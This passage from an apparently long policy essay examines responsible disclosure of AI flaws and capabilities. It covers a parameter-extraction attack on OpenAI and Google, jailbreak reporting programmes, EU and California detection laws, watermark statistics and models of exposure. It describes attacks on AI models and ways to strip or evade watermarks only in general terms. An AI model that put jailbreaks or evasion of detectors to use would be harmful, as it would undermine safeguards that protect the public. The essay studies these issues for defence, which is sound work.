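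The authors got OpenAI's permission before they extracted the parameters, checked the result with the company and then deleted the data. They told every service they knew to be vulnerable about the attack, and several others in case a variant worked there. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder before the paper appeared. At OpenAI's request, the authors left out the exact size of a layer in one newer model.

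The paper discusses several defences, such as giving customers less control over the model's output scores or adding random noise to them. These defences make the services less useful to honest developers, who use the same scores. The companies running the services were best placed to decide which features their customers could do without.

As with DNA screening, defenders were ready in time because only a few companies had to act. OpenAI also knew the true parameters, so it could tell the authors whether their attack had worked. Defenders are rarely this few in number or this able to check a capability paper's results.

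ICML gave the paper one of its best paper awards that summer. But the authors had put it online in March, before ICML had decided whether to accept it, so a warning from an ICML reviewer would have come too late. The companies were safer because the authors followed the customs of security research.

### Where to report a flaw in an AI model

Carlini and colleagues had contacts who answered them, but other researchers often have none, especially when they find a jailbreak (a technique for getting an AI model to ignore its safeguards). Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in August, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they had.

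In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful requests. He included partly redacted screenshots of the model's instructions for building a chemical weapon, but received only an automatic reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. Even with those contacts, he found that companies disputed how serious his findings were and set their own timetables for fixing them.

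Where a company has a programme for reporting jailbreaks, its terms may prevent publication. To report a jailbreak that helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must be accepted into the company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants in Anthropic's programme can't reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. They may also be unable to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that help with hacking is much more open. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

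NeurIPS asks authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. This rule gives authors no guidance if the owner has no procedure for jailbreaks, and it prevents them from publishing if the procedure requires permanent secrecy. For ordinary software flaws, disclosure deadlines keep owners from blocking publication indefinitely.

One reason companies keep jailbreak reports private is that a published jailbreak can help attackers until the developer blocks it. Google has argued that a disclosure programme is unsuitable for such weaknesses because fixing them takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also suspect that companies worry a written report could later help someone sue them for negligence, though the two cite no case in which this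 happened.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed standard report forms, broader disclosure programmes with legal protection for honest researchers, and a way to pass each report to every affected company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house that would also grade the reports, set a limited embargo and publish how long each company took to fix its flaws. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an early tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT's coordination centre, which has handled software flaws since 1988. The tool still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

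A clearing house would help least with open-weight models, because downloaded copies can't be recalled or changed. Developers can release a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one, and even a long disclosure window won't get those copies fixed.

Researchers who find a flaw in a downloaded model can still warn the developer, who may avoid it in the next release, and the companies that host the model, which can filter requests. These warnings would protect only some people, so a rule requiring a complete fix before publication would keep the flaw secret permanently. If the rule required only a warning, researchers could publish knowing that some copies will remain vulnerable.

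### Could reviewers enforce a pairing requirement?

Reviewers have very little time. In 2026, NeurIPS gave them from 29 May to 25 June, and they are unpaid volunteers with several papers to read. They could not collect fresh deepfakes to test a detector on, or hire someone to try to evade it. Even the security specialists at Google's Project Zero have found it hard to confirm that a software flaw was fixed.

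Reviewers could check simpler things, such as whether the authors tested a detector on generators it wasn't trained on, or whether they tried to defeat their own defence. They can also ask for proof that the authors warned the affected company. USENIX asks authors to show reviewers attack code in confidence even when they won't publish it, so reviewers there don't have to judge a defence from a vague description.

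*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for papers claiming that a leading AI model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. Authors would normally publish their evidence. If that would be dangerous, they would show it privately to a confidential panel or to approved auditors and publish a summary. If they couldn't show it even in private, they could mention the claim as background but couldn't use it to argue that the model was safe to release.

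The last part would suit pairing well. A team that wanted credit for a countermeasure would have to let somebody examine it or stop claiming that it worked. But conferences would need to find qualified experts, secure computers and money for the panel. In the AI-designed protein study, the researchers needed well over a year to agree on what to publish and how, so a panel would probably work better outside a conference's fixed timetable.

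Preprints are a more serious obstacle. Researchers commonly put papers online before or during review, and NeurIPS, ICML and USENIX Security all allow it. ICML also lets authors give talks about work under review. Rejecting a paper does not protect people whom its preprint has already put at risk.

A conference can apply its condition to what authors did before they submitted, as USENIX did when it judged whether they had already reported a flaw. NeurIPS or ICML could likewise require authors to confirm that they warned defenders before any public release, including a preprint, and could retract the paper if they lied. The threat of retraction would matter to a doctoral student who needs publications to get a job, but it wouldn't stop someone who only wants attention, and it wouldn't affect preprints that are never submitted to a conference.

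Researchers who delay publication may also lose credit to a rival. Partnership on AI pointed out that researchers had no way to register a discovery without publishing it in full. Conferences could accept a dated hash of a finished paper as evidence of who had the result first, much as Anthropic publishes a hash of each undisclosed software flaw. Researchers would then risk less by waiting.

Small teams would find a strict rule hardest to meet. NeurIPS reminds its reviewers that a first-year graduate student may have written the paper they are reviewing. Such a student may be able to demonstrate an attack but not build the broader defence that, according to Zhang, reviewers expect. Partnership on AI worried that elaborate internal reviews would favour large organisations, and that researchers would avoid a process they found too cumbersome.

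The burden on authors depends on what counts as a countermeasure. A student can send a warning, wait for a reply or give detector builders a few thousand samples of generated text. A rule could also accept a defence that somebody else had built. Partnership on AI suggested a pool of experts to advise researchers on difficult publication decisions, and a quick way to approve low-risk work. These measures would make the rule manageable, but somebody would still have to pay for defences that no student or volunteer can build.

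Companies can avoid conference rules by publishing on their own websites, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. A strict rule might push company researchers to publish more of their work as blog posts, which get no outside review.

Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that NeurIPS still has influence because companies cite its papers in their safety documents, and because ICML and ACL have adopted standards that NeurIPS set first. Company researchers also value acceptance there. That influence might persuade a company to follow an easy rule, such as reporting flaws before publication, but it is unlikely to make one postpone a profitable product for months while someone builds a detector.

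Conferences could enforce a duty to warn more easily than a duty to supply a working countermeasure. Reviewers can read an email to a software maker and check its date, and many security researchers already send such emails. A duty to warn would work fairly well for flaws in software and hosted models. It would do much less about generators of text, voices and video, because authors often have nobody to warn and a company can release the product without submitting a paper.

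## Laws that require a detector for AI-made content

The European Union and California have passed laws that require developers to help the public recognise AI-made content. A government can fine any company that offers a generator without the required safeguards, while a conference can enforce its rules only against people who want to publish there. The laws apply to products, not papers, and neither goes as far as a proposal that researchers made in 2023.

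### The 2023 proposal

A group working through the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative on AI policy, proposed a law that would bar any organisation from releasing a generative model to the public until it had demonstrated a reliable detector for the model's output. Anyone could use the detector for free to check whether the model had produced all or part of a text or picture. The group included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, prominent AI researchers who have warned about the technology's dangers.

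The group held developers responsible for detection. As generators improve, their output loses the patterns that let outsiders recognise it, but a developer can build a generator so that its output stays recognisable. Developers would have to prove that each detector worked by testing it on human and AI-made items it had not seen in training. The group did not want the law to fix acceptable error rates, because these would have to change with the technology.

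The rule would cover large general-purpose models that create content from scratch, but not spelling checkers or simple photo editors. It would exempt a model built for one client and used only inside that company. Businesses that build products on someone else's model would not need their own detectors, since the detector for the underlying model should also recognise their output. Regulators would therefore have fairly few developers to supervise. The group left open whether the rule should also apply to models already in use.

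Forgers will try to evade any detector, for example by paraphrasing text with software. The group asked only for a detector that was reliable "in the current adversarial context", meaning against the methods forgers were using at the time. This makes sense because a fixed technical standard would soon be out of date. But a detector that passes in March may fail in June if someone releases a better paraphraser, and the proposal did not settle what should then happen to a model that millions of people already use.

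Open-weight models were the hardest case. The group pointed out that most open models are modified versions of a few well-known ones. If those few supported detection and their licences required users to keep that support, many modified versions would have it too. Developers might also make the detection code hard to remove. The group accepted that state-backed propagandists would ignore the rule, and left them to ordinary policing.

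Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues returned to the proposal a year later in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (2024) and gave a good reason for making it law. They cite a press report that OpenAI had spent two years debating whether to release a detector that was 99.9% effective on sufficiently long ChatGPT texts. In a survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had reliable detection and a rival did not. A company may therefore lose customers if it is the only one to release a detector, but it risks much less if its rivals have to release one too.

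### Watermarks, traces and logs

The group described three ways to build a detector. The first is a watermark, a hidden pattern that the generator adds to its output. In one common method for text, before picking each word, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding words to split its vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, then favours green words. Readers notice little, because a suitable green word is usually available.

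A detector with the same key repeats the division and counts the green words. If a person wrote *n* words without the key, the count would average *n*/2, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. For 200 words, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7. If 140 of the words are green, the count is more than five standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million human texts.

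The same proportion of green words is much weaker evidence in a short text, since a person has about a 6% chance of using at least 14 green words out of 20. Paraphrasing also weakens the evidence, because a replacement word is green only about half the time. If a paraphraser reduces the count from 140 to 120 in 200 words, a detector that still flags the text would also flag about three in every thousand human texts of that length.

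A watermark in a picture or sound recording is a set of changes too small for people to notice. Developers often combine it with metadata, a note attached to the file that records where the file came from. A digital signature shows whether anyone has altered the note, but can't stop people from removing the note. A screenshot, for instance, creates a new file without the original metadata.

The second way is to look for statistical traces that a generator leaves unintentionally, as Grover's detector did. This method doesn't need the developer's cooperation, but it can fail on a new model.

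In the third method, the developer keeps a private log of everything its model produces. When someone submits a text, the detector searches the log for a match, much as a plagiarism checker searches published essays. A search that compares meaning as well as wording can also find paraphrased copies. The method doesn't change the model's output, but the developer has to store what its users generate, including private material. A match is also weak evidence when the text is a short sentence that many people might write.

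Logs don't work for open-weight models, because the developer never sees what people generate on their own computers. Watermarks added while the model picks words are easy to avoid, because that step usually happens in separate code that users can replace. Developers can train the model itself to produce the watermark, but users can retrain the model to remove it. If the user of a downloaded model wants to avoid detection, a detector can rely only on statistical traces.

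### The European law

The current text of Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that their output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost and the type of content (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

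This duty began on 2 August 2026. The European Union gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, through a set of amendments to the Act called the Digital Omnibus. Each member state's market surveillance authorities enforce the duty, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises some systems itself, including those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

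The Act leaves the technical details to a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). Signatories agree to mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata and a watermark, because neither is good enough alone. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text doesn't need one. Dino Pedreschi, who helped write the 2023 proposal, was a vice-chair of the working group that drafted these rules.

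Signatories must also provide a free detector for their marks. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very heavy use of an expensive detector, but may not charge regulators, journalists, fact-checkers or researchers. This is close to what the 2023 group wanted, and the code goes further on maintenance. Companies must test their detectors before release and regularly afterwards. They may retire one only if its replacement works at least as well and still detects older content. A company that shuts down its detector without replacing it must give the detector to the authorities. OpenAI had no such duty in 2023 when it withdrew its detector for AI-written text.

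Bontcheva and colleagues were less enthusiastic about the other two methods. Companies may keep logs, but only as a supplement to marks. Users must be able to control what a log contains and how long the company keeps it, which protects their privacy but could let a forger avoid leaving a record. Detectors based on statistical traces are optional because the code's drafters considered them too immature to meet the Act's standards. Later tests by Desai and colleagues suggest that this was too pessimistic for texts written entirely by AI, although human writing polished by AI remains hard to recognise.

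The code lets companies limit the number of queries to a detector, so that forgers can't as easily use it to perfect their fakes. Companies may also restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts for now, because unreliable results could mislead the public. A forger might instead copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to discredit it. Companies must test their systems against both kinds of attack.

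European law places a lighter burden of proof on developers than the 2023 proposal does. Developers don't need an official's approval before release. The code calls for them to show "low error rates" but gives no figure. They can use their own tests until experts agree on common ones, and outside testers are optional. A regulator can challenge the results later, but by then the generator may already have millions of users.

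The law also has large gaps for open-weight models. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines that a complete AI system must comply even if its licence is free and open, but someone who publishes only an open-source model, not a working system, has no duty under Article 50. The Commission encourages these developers to add marks anyway, to help companies that build products on their models. These marks would do little against a forger who runs the model privately and removes them.

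### California's free detection tool

California's AI Transparency Act, which the governor signed in September 2024, explicitly requires companies to "make available an AI detection tool at no cost to the user". The tool must let people check whether the company's own system created or altered an image, video or audio recording, and must show any information about the recording or image's origin that it finds in the file. Companies must also collect users' feedback on how well the tool works. In 2025 the state legislature delayed the start date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

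| | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
| Who must comply | Providers of generative systems on the EU market, whatever their size | Makers of systems with over 1 million monthly users that are publicly accessible in California |
| Detector | Output must be detectable; the voluntary code adds a free detector | Free detector required by the statute |
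| Start | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcement | National authorities and the AI Office | State attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation per day |

The user threshold spares students and small companies the cost of running a detector. It also exempts small voice-cloning services, even though a single one is enough to commit fraud. California's law excludes text, the type of content that is hardest to watermark, so it doesn't help teachers check whether AI wrote an essay.

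The California statute sets no accuracy standard for the detector, but it requires the hidden mark to be permanent or extremely difficult to remove, as far as technically possible. A company that licenses its system to others must require them to keep the system's ability to add marks. If the company learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revocation works for a business customer with a contract, but it doesn't delete a downloaded model.

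The 2025 amendment is meant to limit the spread of open-weight models that don't mark their output. From 1 January 2027, websites that host models may not knowingly offer generative systems that don't add the required marks. This should be easier to enforce than a rule aimed at every user, because there are far fewer large hosting sites than people who modify models. The rule won't affect files that people share privately.

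### Early evidence on compliance

In 2025, before these laws took effect, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only 38% had adequate watermarking. Most had no legal duty to mark images at the time, so the figure shows how ready they were for the laws rather than how many were breaking the law.

Marks can also disappear from view after a file leaves the generator, even if no forger removes them. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight social media platforms. Its metadata showed that it was AI-made, but only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real. The European code encourages platforms to preserve metadata but doesn't require them to.

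As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the part of the code on marking and detection, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The total overstates how many developers of generators have joined, because companies that sell detection tools can also sign. The list did not include ElevenLabs, Midjourney, SpaceXAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Companies outside the code must still obey the law if it covers their systems, but they have to show compliance another way.

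Signing the code has practical advantages. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives judged the code adequate in July, and companies that don't sign may face more requests for information, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). Authorities may also reduce a signatory's fine. But signing only commits a company to following the code, and authorities can still investigate whether a signatory's detector works. The duty has covered older systems only since 2 December, so there has been little time to test them.

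Even working detectors are inconvenient when each recognises only one company's output. In June, IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, noted that fact-checkers had to upload an image separately to each company's detector. A negative result shows only that one company's detector found no mark, so the image may still have come from another company or from an open-weight model that adds no mark.

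Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can give their detectors a common interface, run a shared detector, or mark each file with a public signpost showing which detector to use. With a signpost, a fact-checker would usually need only one detector. This would save time and avoid the extra false alarms that Nakajima and Mizuno found when they ran many detectors together.

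### How often a flag is right

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-made items and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. A newspaper uses it to check 10,000 pictures from readers, of which 500 are AI-made. The detector flags 450 of these and 95 of the 9,500 genuine pictures, so 450 of its 545 flags, or 83%, are correct.

If only 50 of the 10,000 pictures are AI-made, the detector correctly flags 45 of them and wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,950 genuine ones, so only about 45 of 145 flags are right, or 31%. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but most of the people accused because of its flags are now innocent, because fakes are rarer.

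If a share *p* of the items are AI-made, and the detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of its flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). A developer can measure *s* and *f* in a laboratory, although both may change with the type of content. But it can't know *p* for every newspaper, school and court that will use the detector.

A law that required 99% accuracy and nothing else would therefore be nearly useless. In the second example, the detector judges about 99% of the pictures correctly, even though more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. A detector that never flagged anything would do slightly better, at 99.5%.

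A better legal standard would set separate limits for missed fakes and false alarms, and specify the kind of content they apply to. If 50 of the newspaper's 10,000 pictures were AI-made and it wanted nine out of ten flags to be right, its detector could wrongly flag at most five of the 9,950 genuine ones, or about one in 2,000. A strong watermark in a long text can easily meet this standard but may not after heavy paraphrasing, so regulators should ask for results on both edited and untouched items.

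The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on what happens after a flag. A platform that uses flags to choose which posts its staff examine first could tolerate many mistakes, but a university that expels students because of a flag could not. Under the European code, companies should explain whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else, which helps users judge how much to trust it. Neither law sets a level of confidence that a school or an employer must reach before punishing someone.

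### Products and papers

A legal duty on products doesn't require researchers to publish a countermeasure with each capability paper. The EU's AI Act exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research, along with their output. A university team can therefore build a voice generator, test it on volunteers and publish the results without supplying a detector. The duty begins if somebody offers the generator to the public as a product.

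A company with a product is usually better able to maintain a detector than researchers, who often move on to their next project after publishing a paper. The company controls the servers that generate the content, knows when it changes the model, and may have income to pay for testing. The risk of a regulator's fine also gives it a reason to keep the detector working.

A law that regulates products can't protect people from everything a paper reveals. A watermark belongs to one version of a generator, so somebody who rebuilds the generator from a published description can leave the watermark out. If OpenAI had watermarked GPT-2's output in 2019, the copy of GPT-2 built by Brown students would have had the same watermark only if they had chosen to add it. A detector trained on OpenAI's published samples might still have recognised the copy's text.

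These laws also cover only some dangerous capabilities. The European Commission's guidelines exempt computer code from marking, so a company doesn't have to mark an exploit that its model writes. Marking an exploit would do little to stop an attack, so a law covering exploit writing would have to require a patch or an early warning to the software's maker.

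## When a published countermeasure protects more than it reveals

If a law required a patch for every exploit an AI model writes, attackers could study the patches too. Whether publishing a countermeasure does more good than harm depends mainly on how quickly people adopt it, how much of the misuse it stops, and what attackers would have learned anyway.

### A simple model of exposure

Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that a new attack works against every target at first, and that the share of unprotected targets halves every 30 days once a countermeasure is available. Exposure is the unprotected share added up over the days on which attackers can use the method. One day of full exposure could be one day with every target unprotected or two days with half of them unprotected.

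If researchers publish the attack and the countermeasure together, total exposure is 30 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 43 days of full exposure. If defenders instead get the countermeasure 90 days before attackers learn the method, the unprotected share of targets halves three times, to one eighth, before attacks begin, and total exposure falls to about 5 days.

For a halving time of *H* days and a head start of *h* days, exposure is (*H* / ln 2) × 2^(−*h*/*H*). If *H* is 30, the first month of head start reduces exposure by about 22 days, but the fourth reduces it by less than 3.

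| Assumption | Published together | 90-day head start |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43 | 5 |
| The method leaks on day 30 | 43 | 22 |
| The method leaks on day 30, nobody notices, and half the targets get no countermeasure before day 90 | 43 | 62 |
| The countermeasure covers 60% of uses (first year of attacks only) | 172 | 149 |
| The unprotected share halves once a year | 527 | 444 |
| Attackers would find the method on day 180 anyway | 43 | 5 |

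A leak on day 30 wastes much of the head start, but the result is still better than publishing everything at once. It becomes worse only if the head start leaves some people out. In the table's third row, half the targets can't protect themselves until day 90, so attackers have 60 days to use the method against them. Publishing immediately would have been better for those people and on average.

The model also assumes that defenders can install the countermeasure without revealing the attack. DNA suppliers could do this, because customers don't see their screening software. Most software makers can't, because attackers can work out the attack from a patch as soon as users receive it. A head start gives a software maker time to write and test the patch, but users are still exposed for about 43 days while they install it.

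Slow adoption also reduces the value of a head start. If building owners replace vulnerable locks at a rate that halves the unprotected share each year, 90 days of warning reduces exposure by only 16%. Making the locks cheaper to replace would probably help more.

### When silence is better

The table compares two ways of publishing, but researchers could also tell nobody. If attackers would never find the method themselves, telling nobody would avoid any exposure. Many people would still accept 5 days of exposure in return for useful research.

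That trade looks much worse if the countermeasure covers only 60% of uses. The other 40% stay exposed however many people adopt it, which adds the equivalent of 146 days of full exposure every year. A head start barely helps, because it only speeds up protection for the uses the countermeasure covers. If attackers would otherwise never learn the method, partial coverage can reverse the decision to publish.

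The decision may reverse again if attackers would have found the method after six months. Publishing early exposes the uncovered 40% of uses for an extra 180 days, equivalent to 72 days of full exposure. But without publication, defenders start using the countermeasure only after they notice the attacks, and each day of unnoticed attacks adds 0.6 days of full exposure that the countermeasure would have prevented. Publishing is therefore better if attacks would otherwise go unnoticed for more than 120 days (72 / 0.6).

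Attackers in Bilge and Dumitras's study used undisclosed flaws for 312 days on average, well past that threshold, but most of those attacks reached few computers. The model counts a day of quiet use by one spy agency as equal to a day of mass attacks by criminals, so it overstates the harm of silence in such cases.

Partial coverage and independent discovery can each change whether to publish at all, while a leak, the third complication, mostly changes how much a head start is worth. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models software makers, users and a hacker, and reaches the related conclusion that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can find new flaws with little effort.

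### How long defenders should have

The exposure model assumes the countermeasure already exists, but often somebody still has to make it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator who chooses how long to keep a flaw secret and a software maker who chooses when to release a patch. As *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result, the best deadline is long enough for the maker to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry. This assumes that the maker can fix the flaw and that a deadline affects how fast it works. Neither is true of a voice generator, because the flaw is the public's trust in voices, which no single maker can patch.

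A similar calculation shows how long a strict pairing requirement could leave targets exposed. Suppose a countermeasure takes a year to develop in secret and attackers would find the method after 180 days. If researchers wait for the countermeasure, attackers can use the method for 185 days while every target is unprotected. Adoption adds the usual 43 days, for a total of 228. Publishing immediately would be better only if the extra attention produced a countermeasure in less than 185 days, about half the time it would take in secret.

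Researchers could also wait until day 180 and then publish without a countermeasure. Attackers already have the method by then, so publication gives them nothing new, but it might lead more people to work on a countermeasure. If this halved the remaining work, exposure would fall to about 136. Only a requirement with a deadline would allow this option, and any fixed deadline is a guess because nobody knows when attackers will find a method.

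Landolt and colleagues identify three conditions for a disclosure window to protect people. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the maker must be able to patch it before they find it, and users must be able to install the patch before attackers turn it into an exploit. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet, so they ask how AI developers should time the release of their models.

In one theoretical model, a developer decides when a defender and an attacker each get a new AI model, and the two then race over a set of software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. A better AI model raises the chance of completing a step in each round, but it doesn't make users install patches sooner. Giving both sides the AI model at once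 can therefore leave the defender no better off, or even worse off. Giving it to the defender first reduces attacks, which supports Anthropic's decision to give defenders Mythos Preview first.

Landolt and colleagues used a panel of language models to estimate each side's abilities, so their result is based on plausible numbers rather than measurements. They also treated defenders as a single player, although a real defender-first programme leaves most defenders out.

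*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) accounts for those excluded defenders. Withholding a model delays only people who can't get a comparable one elsewhere. A well-funded attacker might steal the model or train an imitation on its answers, which a volunteer software maintainer is unlikely to do. Commey's baseline assumes that such attackers need 1.05 years on average to get a substitute, and excluded defenders 1.43 years. After one year, about 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one, so an immediate release would give new access to the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. Casual attackers rarely find substitutes, so they would gain nearly the full benefit of a release.

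Commey also calculates the chance that a head start works, meaning that the chosen defenders finish deploying protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If deployment takes three months on average and attackers need 1.05 years to find a substitute, the chance is about 57% with a three-month head start and 74% with a six-month one. Even with an unlimited head start, it is only 81%, because some attackers find a substitute first. The real chance could be lower, since the calculation leaves out leaks and countermeasures that don't work.

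### What attackers learn from a defence

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to reconcile the programmers' slogan "no security through obscurity" with the military's "loose lips sink ships". Swire sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Open-source programmers publish their code because they expect it to help defenders a lot and attackers very little. An army hides its plans because it expects the opposite. When a disclosure would help both sides a lot, as disclosing many dangerous AI capabilities would, sharing the information with defenders but not with everyone makes sense.

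A countermeasure can be shared privately only if someone can reach the defenders separately from the attackers. Swire concludes that public disclosure is more useful when there are many users, no way to inform only the friendly ones, and nobody who can order them to install a defence. Linux users fit this description fairly well, whereas the DNA industry was small enough for Microsoft to contact privately.

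Secrecy also lasts longer when attackers can't easily try again. A terrorist who tests the guards at an army base may get only one attempt, whereas someone with a copy of a program can attack it thousands of times at home and learn from every failure. A free public detector is more like the program, because a forger can try again as often as necessary.

Swire ranks these effects only as high or low. On his blog, Shostack + Friends (2004), Adam Shostack thought Swire had underestimated how hard it is to judge what attackers learn from each attempt. He warned that guessing too low leads to bad decisions. In the exposure model, a team that expects attackers to need 90 days would predict about 5 days of exposure. If the attackers needed only 10 days, exposure would be 34 days.

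Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire, argues that the important question is which secret a defence relies on. Cryptographers publish their methods and keep only a numerical key secret, because they can easily replace a stolen key and can calculate how hard a key is to guess. This suggests asking what a countermeasure needs to keep secret before requiring its publication. A developer can publish how its watermark works as long as the key stays secret, but a detector that relies on forgers not knowing which clues it looks for may stop working once it is public.

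A study of fingerprint checks at the US border shows that some defences reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) describes how Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja analysed the checks using performance data that the government had published. They found that terrorists could evade the system by making their fingerprints harder to read. They also found that checking more fingers whenever the prints were poor improved the system, even against terrorists who knew exactly how it worked. The government began adopting a version of this remedy.

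One operator ran the fingerprint system and could change the procedure for everyone. The researchers found the remedy along with the weakness, and might have found neither without the public data. Shapiro and Siegel conclude more generally that a government should release such information when society can use it to fix weaknesses faster than terrorists can use it to find them.

### When both sides get stronger

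Many AI capabilities, including automatic flaw-finding, help attackers and defenders do the same work. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked who benefits when both sides put more effort into such work. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, attackers find *A* of them at random, and defenders find *D*. Attackers can then expect to know of *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N* flaws that defenders don't.

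If there are ten flaws and attackers and defenders each find two, attackers can expect to have found 1.6 that defenders missed. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, falls back to 1.6 if each finds eight, and reaches zero if both find all ten. A tool that helps both sides equally therefore favours attackers at first and defenders later, while a countermeasure that helps only defenders is useful throughout. If defenders find eight flaws and attackers find five, attackers can expect to have found only one that defenders missed.

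The same formula helps explain an old argument against looking for flaws at all. If a program has 1,000 flaws and attackers and defenders each find ten, the defenders will miss, on average, 9.9 of the flaws the attackers found. If the defenders find twenty, they will still miss 9.8. In *Paper announcement*, Rescorla told a security mailing list that his data could not rule out a constant rate of flaw discovery over long periods, which would mean that years of repairs had barely reduced the number of flaws left. In that case, he saw no reason to believe that disclosing flaws lowered the total cost of break-ins.

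AI could weaken Rescorla's argument in two ways. Defenders may now be able to find most of a program's flaws instead of a small fraction, and attackers and defenders who use similar tools may find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that more overlap favours defenders, because each repair is then more likely to remove a flaw that attackers have found.

But Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a flaw is harmless once defenders know about it, whereas most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unfixed in November. If defenders found eight of the ten flaws but fixed only one, attackers who found five could still use 4.5 of them on average. The model also covers a single round in which programmers add no new flaws, but in the long run defenders win only if they repair flaws faster than programmers create them.

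More effort by both sides may never favour the defenders against mass-produced fakes. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on defenders eventually being able to cover every point of attack. They doubt that a warship can do this against missiles, because its interceptors would get in one another's way. Some interceptors also miss, so more missiles and more interceptors still mean more hits on the ship. Similarly, a detector that misses 10% of fakes lets through 100 out of 1,000, and 1,000 out of 10,000.

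### How researchers and companies would respond

A requirement would also change how much effort people put into defence. Shapiro and Siegel give the example of a chemical plant whose owner would pay for repairs after an attack but not for most of the medical care and lost business nearby. The owner therefore spends too little on security. Researchers who publish a dangerous capability are in a similar position, since other people bear most of the harm. A requirement would make them contribute to the defence.

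Some evidence suggests that outside pressure can produce defences. Shapiro and Siegel report that public audits of weak security at US nuclear plants helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. But *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* found no good data showing that embarrassment makes software companies write safer programs. The nuclear industry had a regulator that could impose new standards, which may explain why publicity worked better there.

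Rewards for disclosure can also backfire. Shapiro and Siegel cite an analysis for Congress of private companies that run critical infrastructure. These companies are more likely to tell the government about their weaknesses when they are protected from lawsuits, but that protection reduces their incentive to fix the weaknesses. A pairing requirement could have the same effect if researchers could avoid blame by attaching a countermeasure, whether or not it worked.

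Researchers would also have a reason to choose whichever acceptable countermeasure took the least work, and the poor answers on many conference checklists suggest that some would. A weak countermeasure does harm if people rely on it instead of a better one. Suppose a bank stops 80% of voice-cloning fraud by calling customers back, then buys a detector that catches 60%. If the two work independently, using both stops 92%. If the bank trusts the detector and drops the calls, it stops only 60%, and twice as many frauds succeed as before.

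Some researchers might respond to the requirement by not publishing. Companies already have competitive reasons to keep results secret, which *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats separately from security reasons. If a company withheld a paper but sold a product based on it, customers, including some attackers, would have the capability, while outside defenders would know less about how it worked.

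*The Hydraulic Theory of Disclosure Regulation and Other Costs of Disclosure* makes a related argument about financial law. Executives who must disclose one kind of behaviour may shift to another that regulators like even less. This is a theory about executives, not evidence about scientists, but it suggests that a regulator should count the papers that go unpublished because of a requirement as well as the countermeasures it produces.

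### For and against a general rule

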